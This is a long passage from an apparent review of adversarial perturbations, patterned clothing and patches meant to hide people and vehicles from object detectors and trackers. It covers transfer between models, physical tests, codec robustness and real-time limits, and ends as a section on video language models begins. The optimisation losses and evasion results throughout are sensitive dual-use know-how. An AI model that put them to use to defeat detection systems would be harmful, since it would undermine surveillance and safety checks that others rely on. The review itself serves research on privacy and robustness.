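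Perturbations can transfer better between models that share training as well as between those that share a backbone. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to recognise faked faces. These are not object detectors, but the study varied the backbone, the initial training and the later training data separately, so their effects can be compared. With one attack, sharing the exact backbone had the largest effect, raising the success rate by 22 percentage points. With another, which averages over small rotations, shifts and noise, sharing the initial training added 21 points and sharing the later training data added 19, both more than sharing the backbone. For printed patches on pedestrians, *AdvSerial* (2026) attributes poor transfer between detector families to their detection heads and training objectives.

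If training data affects transfer between object detectors too, most benchmarks probably overstate how well perturbations transfer to a detector trained on private footage. All seven detectors in the comparison by Winter and colleagues, for example, were trained on the public COCO dataset.

The choice of surrogate also makes a large difference. Mamede and colleagues found average success rates of 7% and 20% for the two attacks on unseen classifiers. When they picked the most effective perturbation for each image after testing, the rate rose to 64%, even without surrogates that shared the target's backbone or full training set. A protector usually has to publish one version of an image without knowing which would have worked.

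### Attacks on newer detectors

In February 2026, Winter and colleagues wrote that no attack in their benchmark could defeat modern detectors under realistic black-box conditions. A month later, Liang and Pun's *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* reported much stronger transfer to several recent models.

Liang and Pun build on classifier attacks that average the gradient over randomly transformed copies of an image. Some copies are rotated, and others are cut into blocks and shuffled. This works for classifiers because a shuffled picture of a dog keeps the label "dog". A detector must also locate the dog, which the transformation may have moved, but earlier attacks still computed the loss with its box in the old place. Liang and Pun move the boxes along with the image, and split a box if the shuffling cuts through it.

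They made perturbations on YOLOv5-s, a small detector from 2020, with a budget of 10/255 and ten steps. The table shows results for one of the four attacks they adapted. The scores use COCO's stricter version of mAP.

| Target | Clean mAP | Boxes left in place | Boxes moved with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-x | 51.32 | 15.03 | 2.59 |
| YOLOv12-l | 50.85 | 16.11 | 3.10 |
| RT-DETR-l | 51.90 | 19.28 | 5.73 |
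| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 33.70 | 10.73 | 1.31 |
| SSD, VGG16 | 24.92 | 17.23 | 10.59 |

RT-DETR, a transformer detector, loses 89% of its score, and YOLOv12, which relies heavily on attention, loses 94%. SSD, one of the oldest detectors in the test, loses the smallest share. A newer design or the use of attention therefore doesn't reliably stop transfer, and a small, freely available surrogate can be enough to make a perturbation that transfers.

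Liang and Pun didn't test a detector with a Swin backbone, so DINO's resistance may still hold. Their segmentation results suggest that a transformer backbone helps somewhat. They made perturbations on a model with a ResNet-50 and measured how well the regions predicted by other models overlapped the true ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The scores of the six other convolutional models fell to between 2 and 8. The two transformer models kept the highest scores, but one fell from 71.94 to 8.34 and the other from 62.98 to 23.33.

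## Which visible changes do people accept, and do they hide objects from detectors?

Perturbations that transfer well often need budgets large enough to make them visible. A protector could therefore make a visible change that looks like part of the picture, such as a colour filter, a watermark or a patterned shirt. Such a change can alter pixel values by much more than 8/255 without looking like damage.

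### Making a change look natural

In *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary (2025) studies "unrestricted" adversarial examples, which keep an image's meaning but need not be imperceptible. Jabary argues that the usual imperceptibility requirement describes real threats poorly.

Recolouring is a simple case. Instead of changing each pixel separately, a program searches for the settings θ of one colour adjustment g, which it applies to the whole picture x:

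$$\min_\theta \; L(g_\theta(x)) + \lambda D(\theta)$$

Here L is the attack loss, D is a penalty for implausible colours, and λ is the weight on that penalty. Suppose the adjustment changes the sky's colour from (120, 170, 220) to (150, 170, 200). The largest change is 30 levels, nearly four times the common budget of 8, but the whole sky changes in the same way, so the adjustment adds no grain and looks like a warm filter.

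With a watermark, the logo's design stays fixed and the program adjusts only its position, size and transparency. A white logo at 30% opacity raises a pixel value of 100 to about 147, which is a visible change, but viewers are used to logos.

A colour adjustment may have only a few dozen settings, compared with the 270,000 values in a 300-by-300 colour image. That may not be enough to lower the score of every candidate box around every person. None of the recolouring attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested met their standard for looking natural, though viewers might still accept such pictures. Those attacks targeted classifiers, so the results don't show whether recolouring would hide a person from a detector.

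Designers of printed patterns can restrict the search in a similar way. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents camouflage built from cells, each of which surrounds a point called a seed. The colours come from a fixed palette, such as woodland or desert, and the program moves only the seeds. A spot p in the pattern gets the colour

$$f(p) = \sum_i w_i(p)\,c_i, \qquad w_i(p) = \frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}$$

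where c_i is the colour of seed i, d_i(p) is its distance from the spot, and τ sets how soft the borders are. With τ = 0.001, if the nearest seed is 0.050 away and the next 0.052, the spot takes 88% of its colour from the nearest. If the next seed is 0.060 away, the nearest supplies more than 99.99%. The slight softness matters because with perfectly sharp borders, a tiny movement of a seed would usually change no pixel, and the gradient would be zero. The pattern has 196,608 colour values, but its 256 seeds have only 512 coordinates.

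Another option is to leave the pixels free and penalise unwanted patterns. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, add this appearance term to the loss of their patch, TriPatch:

$$L_{app} = (\mu - 0.5)^2 + \max(0,\, \sigma_{min} - \sigma) + \lambda\,\|\nabla p\|^2$$

Here μ is the patch's average value on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the spread of its values. The last part grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. The term therefore penalises patches that are very dark, very bright, nearly uniform or grainy. But blurry red and green blobs could avoid all of these penalties, so the term helps with printing more than with natural appearance. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the patch could look more natural.

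The Voronoi study describes its patterns as ones people cannot tell from ordinary Voronoi patterns, but it includes no test with viewers. Even if people cannot tell the two apart, passers-by would still see someone wearing camouflage.

### Patterns placed in the scene

A printed pattern doesn't degrade the video, and its wearer needs no access to the camera. But the pattern has to keep working after printing, from different angles and distances, and in changing light.

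In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of frames filmed from a moving car. The classifier labelled the sign but did not have to locate it in the street. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) took on the harder task of hiding a person from a detector, YOLOv2, using a handheld patch. Lim, Davis and colleagues (2020) tested printed posters and clothes and measured how well such patterns transfer between detectors.

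The usual approach is to optimise the pattern's average effect over many simulated conditions:

$$\min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L(R(x, p, t))\right]$$

R is a rendering program that draws the pattern p on a person in image x under conditions t, such as angle, distance and lighting. Each round uses a random sample of conditions, and the gradient passes back through the renderer to the pattern.

A pattern can have a low average detection confidence across viewing angles and still fail at some of them. Suppose a detector reports a person when its confidence reaches 0.5. A pattern that gives 0.40 from the front and 0.45 from the side averages 0.425 and hides the person from both angles. Another that gives 0.05 and 0.70 has a lower average, 0.375, but the person is still detected from the side.

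*AdvSerial* applies this approach to clothing seen from high-mounted street cameras. It renders the pattern on moving 3D figures to account for bending limbs and folds in the fabric. It also aims for long, unbroken runs of frames in which the detector misses the wearer, because a tracker can often bridge a short gap. Its loss therefore gives a frame more weight when more consecutive missed frames precede it. In a simple version, a detection after seven missed frames counts eight times as much as one in the first frame.

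Printers can't reproduce every colour, so the Voronoi patterns start from printable palettes. Their effect still depends heavily on the exact colours. Repainting a finished pattern in another palette removed almost all of the effect, and lightening a single dark green in one pattern raised the detector's average precision by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fading or coloured light could change the colours in similar ways, though the researchers haven't tested printed versions.

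The pattern can also go on the camera lens or across the scene instead of on the person. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2021) describes a translucent lens sticker that stopped detectors from finding 42.27% of stop signs. The detectors still found nearly 80% of other objects. A lens sticker might suit someone who owns the camera and wants to hide objects from detectors, because it alters every frame before recording, but viewers also see the altered picture. *Adversarial Background* (Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues) instead describes a pattern spread across the whole scene. When shown on a 70-inch monitor, the pattern prevented detection in 70% of video frames.

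### Do these patterns hide people from detectors?

*AdvSerial* compares its pattern in simulation with older ones and with plain patches. It uses the patterns that the original teams released, so the comparison also serves as an outside test of the older work. The table gives the percentage of people that each detector missed, at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. NatPatch, from 2021, uses an image generator to make its patches look natural.

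| Pattern | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 17.0 | 5.5 |
| Plain grey | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Random noise | 14.3 | 6.3 |
| 2019 person patch | 52.6 | 25.7 |
| NatPatch | 69.1 | 27.4 |
| AdvSerial | 89.7 | 79.2 |

The 2019 patch still works on YOLOv2, the detector it was made for, but hardly at all on recent ones. The smallest versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 detected 92–97% of the people with this patch. YOLOv8 detected 63.8% of the people with an AdvSerial pattern made using YOLOv2, and YOLOv10 detected 67.1%, but YOLOv12 still detected 92.4%.

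AdvSerial also transfers unevenly between detector families. A pattern made on YOLOv5 hid 87.1% of people from YOLOv2. Patterns made on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, hid about 74% from YOLO models, but patterns made on YOLO models hid only 16–62% from Deformable DETR and 4–30% from Faster R-CNN.

That last range conflicts with the 79.2% in the table, although the study attributes both to a pattern made on YOLOv2. The higher figure may come from a pattern made on Faster R-CNN itself, or from different test conditions. Until the researchers explain the difference, the lower range is the safer estimate for someone who doesn't know which detector they will face.

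TriPatch's transfer results are also hard to interpret. Yan and colleagues tested eight detectors, the newest of them YOLOv9, and scored each one's detections without a patch as 100 mAP. On one set of pedestrian photographs, mAP fell below 45 for every combination of training detector and target. But the paper's table headings and text are inconsistent about which detector was the target. A patch trained on YOLOv2 leaves Faster R-CNN at 1.15 mAP according to the headings and 44.25 according to the text. The text is more plausible because it has Faster R-CNN most vulnerable to the patch trained on it, as one would expect.

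The Voronoi patterns reduced detection more when they covered all of a person's clothing than when they appeared on a patch. With a patch pasted onto people in ordinary photographs, YOLOv10's average precision was 0.39–0.42, compared with 0.45 for unoptimised patterns in the same colours. With patterns covering all the clothing on computer-generated people, it was 0.26–0.29, compared with 0.59–0.70 for unoptimised ones. The clothing patterns also lowered the scores of other YOLO models from versions 9 to 12 by an average of 0.37, though the largest YOLOv9 lost only 0.18. The study tested only YOLO detectors, and its strongest results come from computer-generated people.

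### What happens in front of a real camera

The *AdvSerial* team also printed their pattern on clothes and filmed people with a surveillance camera mounted 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres outdoors. In ten videos, the wearers stood, walked, ran and swung their arms. The table gives the percentage of detections by a small YOLOv5 at a confidence threshold of 0.5. AdvTexture is an older pattern that covers the whole garment.

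| Clothing | Standing | Running | Swinging arms | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NatPatch | 75.4 | 82.5 | 88.7 | 85.3 |
| AdvTexture | 8.4 | 48.9 | 61.3 | 53.3 |
| AdvSerial | 8.7 | 15.8 | 29.3 | 35.6 |

AdvSerial has a large physical effect, but the result is white-box because the team made the pattern on the same YOLOv5 used to test it. Even so, the detector found a walking person 35.6% of the time. At the camera's 25 frames per second, that would be about nine detections a second, more than enough for anyone who needs only a few. Patterns made on two older YOLO models also failed almost completely from some angles behind the wearer.

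How many people the pattern hides also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. In a set of 525 real images, the pattern lowered the detector's average confidence from 0.84 to 0.39, and confidence fell below the threshold of 0.5 in 392 images. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.25, the detector would probably detect many of the people in those 392 images.

A vision system can also follow someone without detecting them again in every frame. In simulation, AdvSerial disrupted trackers that rely on a detector, raising the failure rate of one of them, ByteTrack, from 8.5% to 89.5%. It barely affected SiamRPN++, which searches each frame for something that looks like the person it is already following and whose failure rate rose from 4.6% to 6.2%.

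Yan and colleagues tested TriPatch under much easier conditions. They printed patches 24 cm square and placed people 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly or turned by 30 degrees. They report high success rates and describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance, but street cameras are usually much further away. A patch would have to be 1.6 metres wide to look as large at 10 metres as theirs did at 1.5 metres.

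### Public demonstrations

In 2025 the musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan demonstrated noise patterns that stopped software from reading licence plates correctly but left the plates readable to people. Altering a plate may be illegal. DeFlockILM's *The Sticker That Blinds Flock's AI* (2026), a page from a campaign against roadside cameras in Wilmington, North Carolina, makes a broader claim in its title about Flock, a company whose cameras read plates and record details such as a car's make and colour. Supporting that claim would require driving the same car past a Flock camera many times, with and without the sticker.

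Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional from Kansas City, took a patterned car past a Flock camera. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he and the car channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a pattern from his noRecognition project for the Def Con security conference in August 2026. Swearingen said the test proved the pattern was effective. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports the project's account that the camera recorded the car but raised no alert, and notes that the camera's alert logs are unpublished. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* describes a single physical test on one camera, with no independent audit or complete video published.

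TechSpot also reports Swearingen's claims that the project has run about 31 million tests and produced patterns that between them defeat all 11 detection programs it targeted. The project acknowledges that no single pattern yet defeats all 11, according to Centrum.cz. Assodigitale points out that the scores come from digital tests with simulated printing and filming, and with full access to the models' weights. On a detector extracted from a real camera, the best pattern prevented detection in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. That is a substantial white-box result in simulation, but it gives little indication of how a hoodie would perform on the street. The project sells such clothing, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

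The artist Simon Weckert has made brightly patterned shirts called "Digital Camouflage". Dorn (2026) says in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems* that the shirts use adversarial patterns to confuse person detectors. This describes their purpose, but a buyer would still need to know which detectors the shirts had fooled, at what distance and how often.

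### What a fair test has to rule out

Detectors also miss people in ordinary clothes. Shams, Nassi and colleagues (2025), in *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras*, filmed a person standing still from three distances, eight angles and three camera heights, in four kinds of light. Faster R-CNN's average confidence for the same person ranged from 0.55 to 1.0. Its confidence was often lowest when the person stood side-on to the camera. In some side-on positions, YOLOv3's recorded confidence was zero.

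Shams and colleagues then ran five detectors on public footage from Tokyo, New York and San Francisco, and mapped their average confidence at each place in the frame. All five had weak spots, such as far from the camera or behind a pole. The maps may understate these weaknesses, because the averages leave out people the detector missed entirely. Routes chosen to avoid high confidence gave only a modest advantage. With Faster R-CNN, peak confidence averaged 0.71 on these routes, compared with 0.80 on direct or random ones.

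When a demonstration shows a detector losing someone who puts on a patterned shirt, the cause could be the person's position rather than the shirt. A fair test would film the same person on the same route, in the same light, in at least three garments: the adversarial one, a plain one of the same cut, and one with an unoptimised pattern in the same colours. The plain garment shows how often the detector misses the person anyway. The unoptimised pattern shows whether the arrangement of the colours matters or whether any busy design would work as well.

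Such controls can greatly change how published success rates should be interpreted. In the AdvSerial tests, a plain white patch had a success rate of 98.9% against YOLOv2 at a very strict IoU threshold of 0.9, because the detector's boxes rarely fitted that tightly. In another of those tests, two older patterns each had a success rate of 36.2% against a 3D detector, but the detector also missed 36.0% of unaltered people, so the patterns had essentially no effect. On simulated clear nights, one AdvSerial pattern had a success rate of 79.2%, but the detector missed 30.6% of people without it, so the pattern accounts for about 49 percentage points.

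According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a secondhand account of noRecognition, the project subtracts the score of a plain black garment of the same area from each pattern's score. The Yaris needed a similar control, because the camera might also have missed the car without its wrap. If it missed the unwrapped car on one pass in five, a single miss with the wrap would be weak evidence that the wrap worked, but five misses in five passes would happen by chance only about once in 3,000 such sets.

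### Hidden from software, conspicuous to people

A shirt with a loud pattern may hide its wearer from a detector but make them the first person a human observer notices. The camera still records the wearer, so a guard who has seen the shirt once can easily find it again in the footage. For someone trying to pass unnoticed, the shirt could be worse than ordinary clothes.

More natural patterns might avoid this problem, but it is unclear how much effectiveness they lose. *AdvSerial* attributes NatPatch's weak results in the paper's physical test to the need to look natural. However, the paper's own pattern was made using the detector in that test, while the released NatPatch was probably made using an older one. In the paper's simulation on YOLOv2, NatPatch hid more people than the conspicuous 2019 patch.

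A protector has less reason to worry about drawing attention when the viewers are on the same side. Viewers of a match can accept players in strange shirts, and the picture stays sharp. But everyone the protector wants to hide would have to wear a pattern, including spectators and passers-by, and the clothes would not hide the ball, the pitch or the on-screen score.

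## Does the effect survive compression, motion and live video?

A protector who alters the video itself can perturb everything in view, including the ball and the on-screen score, but loses control of the picture once it leaves the camera. An encoder compresses the frames, and a streaming platform usually decodes them and re-encodes them at several sizes. The reader's software decodes one of these copies, selects some frames, perhaps one or two a second, and resizes them to fit its detector. In most experiments so far, researchers passed the altered pixels straight to the detector, skipping these steps.

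### How a codec discards fine detail

A codec is a method of compressing and decompressing video. H.264, one of the most common, works on small blocks of pixels:

1. The encoder separates brightness from colour and usually stores colour at half the resolution in each direction. Colour noise that changes from pixel to pixel mostly averages out at this point.
2. It predicts each block from neighbouring blocks or earlier frames and keeps only the difference.
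3. It rewrites the difference as a mix of fixed patterns, from smooth to finely chequered. A number called a coefficient gives the strength of each pattern.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. This rounding, called quantisation, removes most of the fine detail.

The step size is about 8 at quality level 22, 16 at level 28 and 64 at level 40. In the popular encoder x264, this level is roughly controlled by a setting called the constant rate factor (CRF), which defaults to 23.

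Suppose a perturbation changes the brightness of every pixel in a 4-by-4 block by 8, up or down at random. The change spreads over all 16 coefficients, at about 8 each. On a plain wall, where the block contains little else, a step size of 64 rounds them all to zero, which removes the perturbation. If the ups and downs instead match one of the fixed patterns, the whole change goes into a single coefficient of 32. A step size of 16 leaves that coefficient intact, though a step size of 64 would probably still remove it.

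In busy areas, the encoder rounds the sum of the image and the perturbation. With a step size of 16, an image coefficient of 20 rounds to 16. If the perturbation adds 8, the total of 28 rounds to 32, doubling the change. If it subtracts 8, the total of 12 rounds to 16, erasing the change. Compression therefore changes the pattern of a perturbation as well as weakening it, and the change in pattern can remove the perturbation's effect even if its overall strength is preserved.

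A live-stream encoder can't predict noise that is new in every frame, so it has to use data to encode that noise each time. If the stream has a fixed data rate, the encoder compensates with a larger quantization step, which damages the perturbation and worsens the picture for viewers.

### Perturbations after compression

Ordinary detection tolerates a lot of compression. In *Impact of Video Compression on the Performance of Object Detection Systems*, O'Byrne, Sugrue and colleagues (2022) ran YOLOv5 on 50 surveillance videos at five CRF settings, where a higher CRF means more compression. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.894 at CRF 22 and 0.887 at CRF 37, although the quantization step size was more than five times as large at CRF 37 and the average data rate fell from 2.32 to 0.34 megabits per second. The score dropped to 0.76 only at CRF 47, with the worst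 results for small or fast-moving objects and dark scenes. Compression can therefore damage a faint perturbation across a wide range of settings while barely reducing detection accuracy.

Someone protecting images can prepare for compression by optimising the perturbation's average effect over many random changes to the image, as designers of printed patterns do for angles and lighting. The rounding step in compression gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. Researchers therefore often replace the codec with smoother operations that degrade the image in similar ways.

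In *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues did this with blur, noise, small shifts and resizing, averaging over 12 random transformations at every step. They wanted detectors of faked faces to classify fake frames as real, and had full access to those detectors. The table shows the percentage of frames that fooled one detector, XceptionNet, before and after MJPEG compression, which stores each frame as a separate JPEG.

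| Perturbation | Average largest change, in levels out of 255 | Uncompressed | After MJPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 99.85 | 58.46 |
| Plain, stronger | 2 | 99.85 | 74.69 |
| Optimised over transformations | 2 | 99.91 | 84.96 |
| Optimised over transformations, stronger | 3 | 99.91 | 98.23 |

The success rate after compression was 40 percentage points higher in the last row than in the first. The transformations added only about 10 of those points at equal perturbation strength, and the rest came from making the perturbation stronger.

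The strongest version also survived H.264. Under heavy compression, at a quantisation level of 40, it still fooled XceptionNet in 80.39% of frames and a second detector, MesoNet, in 90.50%, so strong compression does not always remove perturbations. But heavy compression may also hide the traces that reveal a fake, so the result would be more informative with the detectors' error rates on unaltered fakes at the same level. Changing a known classifier's output from "fake" to "real" is also easier than suppressing every box around a pedestrian.

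Later results are mixed. *CivicBench* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated political video. Of the perturbations that had let AI-made clips pass the detector STREAM, 74% still worked after compression at CRF 23. After a simulated upload, which shrank the clip to a height of 360 pixels, compressed it at CRF 28 and enlarged it again, 45% still worked. For another detector, Tau-Anchor, 84% survived ordinary compression but only 14% survived the upload. Optimising the perturbations with the upload steps included didn't help against Tau-Anchor.

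*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that light JPEG compression slightly weakened the attacks on single images. Stronger compression was not an effective defense, because it also made the detectors worse at their normal task.

Hurtik and Sochor (2026), in *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, measured this trade-off for face recognition. They compressed 112-by-112-pixel face pictures to at most 1,024 or 512 bytes, small enough for a barcode on an identity document. Before compression, a perturbation of up to about 15 levels lowered a face's similarity to its original from 1.0 to 0.63, a drop of 0.37. The table shows how much of that drop remained after compression, and how often one recognition system made errors on unperturbed compressed faces.

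| Codec | Gap left, 1,024 bytes | Gap left, 512 bytes | Error on clean faces, 1,024 bytes | Error on clean faces, 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 3.23% | 19.5% |
| JPEG | 0.261 | 0.056 | 0.25% | 33.4% |
| Hurtik and Sochor's learned codec | 0.333 | 0.350 | 0.14% | 0.22% |

At 512 bytes, JPEG and JPEG 2000 remove nearly all of the perturbation's effect, but they also remove much of what identifies the person. The learned codec, a neural network trained to preserve identity, keeps both the effect and the identifying detail. If video services adopt codecs of this kind, perturbations could last longer. These results come from still images under extreme compression, and a video codec can also draw on earlier frames, so the numbers don't apply directly to streaming.

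### Resizing

Detectors often process a smaller image than viewers see. If software shrinks a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide by averaging, each 3-by-3 group of pixels becomes one. Random changes of 8 levels shrink to about 2.7, and a fine chequered pattern nearly cancels out. A change that is the same across the whole group keeps its full strength.

Winter and colleagues let AFOG change pixel values by up to 30 levels, which is not especially faint, yet resizing alone removed most of the attack's effect on DETR. AFOG cut DETR's score by 84% before resizing and by 17% after.

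Someone who knows how a video will be resized can account for that when optimising the perturbation. *Protecting Your Video Content* (2025) did this for perturbations against a video language model, and they remained effective after the video shrank from 224 to 112 pixels on each side. The paper also reports that the perturbations survived conversion from one file format to another, but that test used FFV1, a lossless codec, so it is little evidence that they would survive the lossy compression used in streaming.

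Without knowing the reader's input size, the protector can use coarser patterns, which survive averaging better but are also easier to see.

### Distance, position and viewing angle

Objects in a video move, turn and change size, so a pattern that stays fixed in the frame has to work wherever they appear. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, tested this at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They used infrared videos of nine vehicles, including tanks and a pickup truck, filmed at distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 metres across, so the camera recorded it from every side.

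They trained one universal pattern, with a budget of 8/255, on the videos from 1,500 metres and added it to the videos from the other seven distances. YOLOv3's mAP, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell from 0.55 to 0.07. A shuffled version of the pattern lowered it only to 0.46, and random noise had no effect. A pattern trained on only two of the vehicles lowered mAP on the other seven from 0.62 to 0.02.

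These results show that one pattern can still work despite large changes in size, position and orientation. The evidence is weaker at the greatest distance, 4,500 metres, because the detector scored only 0.10 there even without the pattern. The conditions also favoured the attack, because the researchers knew the detector's weights, added the pattern digitally and did not compress the result.

The pattern worked less well on ordinary daylight video, where a version trained for that camera cut the detector's mAP from 0.70 to 0.19. Patterns also transferred poorly between cameras. The one trained on daytime infrared reduced mAP on daylight video by only 29%, and the one trained on daylight video reduced it by 7% on daytime infrared and 2% on night-time infrared. Each type of recording had its own trained detector, so these tests changed the detector's weights as well as the camera or lighting.

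### Twenty-two minutes for one second

At 30 frames per second, a program has 33 milliseconds to alter each frame. The attacks that Winter and colleagues timed are far slower:

| Attack | Time per image | Time for one second of video |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 84 s | 42 minutes |
| OSFD | 44 s | 22 minutes |
| EBAD | 17 s | 8.5 minutes |

They ran these on a TITAN RTX, a graphics card from 2018. A card ten times as fast would still be 132 times too slow for OSFD. In principle, 1,320 TITAN RTX cards could keep up by processing different frames in parallel, but the video would reach viewers at least 44 seconds late. That delay might be acceptable for a football match, but not for a camera in a hospital ward.

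Reusing work between frames saves much of this time. In *Adversarial Detection*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2022) attacked YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with gradient steps that took 41 milliseconds each, and 20 steps took 780 milliseconds. For live video, they started from the previous frame's perturbation, because consecutive frames are so similar. One step per frame then gives about 24 frames per second. After a cut to another camera, the perturbation has to build up again, and the detector may get several clear frames before it does. Wu and colleagues only wanted to make the detector report objects that weren't there. Hiding everyone in view is harder, and these times also assume access to the target detector.

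*Can Tainted Pixels Expose Deepfake Videos?* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents TaintedPixels, a method that adds faint stripes to the blue values of a face so that face-swapping tools produce visible purple and yellow blotches. The method optimises the stripes on a sample of frames and applies the resulting pattern to the rest. This takes about 150 seconds per video on an H100, a high-end GPU, so it suits recordings better than live streams.

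The researchers describe their protection as robust to H.264 compression, which lowered the rate at which software recognised forgeries made from protected videos as fake by 4.27%. The protection had raised that rate from 81.49%, for unprotected videos, to 90.89%. A drop of about four points would therefore erase more than 40% of the gain, unless compression also makes forgeries made from unprotected videos harder to recognise.

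A universal pattern is faster still, but TOG's did much less damage than perturbations made for each image. Phantom Sponges reduced mAP by only 2–19% in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, partly because its design spares real objects. The TNO pattern did much better, probably because the detector it targeted recognised only vehicles and all the footage was of the same kind. A protector with one fixed camera and a known detector would have similar conditions. The reader can also estimate a fixed pattern from its many copies and subtract it.

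A trained generator, which needs only one pass per frame, falls between these options. The 2018 generator was weaker than TOG, and its perturbations were more visible. Newer generators may do better, but each is trained to fool particular detectors, so fooling vision systems it wasn't trained against remains a problem.

### Flicker

If a program perturbs each frame separately, the noise can change completely from one frame to the next. If each pixel can change by up to 8 levels, one that is 8 levels too bright in one frame can be 8 too dark in the next, a jump of 16. The eye partly averages out such fast changes, but viewers may still see plain walls shimmer. The codec can add a slower pulse because it regularly encodes a whole frame from scratch, and the noise in that frame may be stronger or weaker than in the frames around it.

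Keeping the pattern still removes the shimmer but creates another fault. When the camera pans, the scene slides past behind a stationary texture, as if the viewer were looking through a dirty window. The best option for viewers is probably a pattern that moves with the surfaces in the scene. A program can encourage this by adding a term to its loss:

$$L_{total} = L_{attack} + \lambda\,\|\delta_t - W(\delta_{t-1})\|^2$$

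δ_t is the perturbation in frame t, and W shifts the previous frame's perturbation along with the motion in the scene. A larger λ gives a steadier picture and helps with compression, since the codec predicts frames from earlier ones in much the same way. But it also limits how much the perturbation can adapt to each new frame, which may weaken the attack.

Measures for single frames can't detect flicker. PSNR, for example, is the same whether a video has identical noise in every frame or new noise of the same strength in each. Hu and colleagues limit the average LPIPS over a group of frames and make the pattern slightly stronger in fast-moving areas, where movement hides fine detail. Neither step compares the noise in one frame with the noise in the next. Their viewing test is more informative because the forty participants watched whole videos. They flagged 3.26% of the protected videos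 as suspicious or fake, compared with 0.8% of the originals. The question was about forgery, so participants may have noticed flicker without reporting it.

### One readable frame can be enough

Most studies report the share of images or frames in which an attack works. Someone who wants to know whether a particular person was present may need only one frame in which it fails. If the reader succeeds in a share q of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n frames is

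$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

Suppose a perturbation works in 95% of frames, so q = 0.05. A reader sampling ten frames has a 40% chance of getting at least one where the perturbation fails. With all 300 frames of a ten-second clip, the chance is above 99.9999%. Keeping it to 5% would require the perturbation to fail in no more than about one frame in 5,850.

By this standard, even strong results leave many frames in which the attack fails. In one of the TNO tests, a pattern at the chosen budget of 8/255 reduced the detector's recall to 4%. A one-minute video has 1,800 frames, so a vehicle would be detected in about 72 of them at that rate. In the deepfake study, XceptionNet correctly identified about 20% of frames after heavy H.264 compression, or 59 out of 300. That is good enough for a forger if the final verdict depends on the majority of frames, but useless to someone trying to keep their face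 from being recognised.

Real frames aren't independent, however. Van Lier and colleagues trained their detector on only every fifteenth frame because neighbouring frames added almost nothing new. If a perturbation fails on one frame, it will probably fail on the next. If the result stays the same for a full second at a time, the reader has only ten independent chances in a ten-second clip, and the probability that at least one succeeds is back to 40%. In the extreme case, the perturbation works throughout 95% of clips and fails throughout the other 5%, so the reader's chance per clip is 5%. The average number of readable frames is 15 per clip in all three cases, but in the last case they all come from the 5% of clips where the perturbation fails.

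Correlated failures can also help the reader. Tracking software often waits for several detections in a row before accepting an object as real. If it requires detections in three consecutive frames and failures are independent, the chance of success in 300 frames drops from near certainty to about 3.5%. If success and failure each come in runs of a full second, every successful run contains 30 readable frames, so the rule leaves the chance at 40%.

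In recorded video, a tracker can follow a person backwards as well as forwards from the first detection. If the perturbation fails for one second, the tracker may reveal where the person came from and where they went, even if the perturbation fooled the detector in all other frames.

Hussain and colleagues also attacked a deepfake detector that analyses seven frames together. With full access to the detector, they fooled it on every uncompressed sequence, but the largest pixel change averaged about 9 levels, compared with 1 for XceptionNet. When they could only query the detector, the plain attack worked on 24% of compressed sequences and the version optimised over transformations on 51%.

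## Can video be kept readable for people but not for video language models?

A video language model also combines several frames, but it answers questions in text instead of drawing boxes or giving a verdict. An operator can give it hospital ward footage and ask who came in, what they were carrying and whether anyone fell. A perturbation that hides people from a detector may not stop the model from answering these questions, because the two kinds of model process images differently.

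### From frames to text

A typical video language model works in four steps:

1. The software picks a few frames, usually at equal intervals.
2. A visual encoder, often a version of CLIP, turns each frame into lists of numbers that describe small areas of the picture.
3. A smaller network, the projector, converts these lists into the form in which the language model handles pieces of words, called tokens.
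4. The language model takes the converted frames and the question, and produces an answer one token at a time until it produces a special token that ends the answer.

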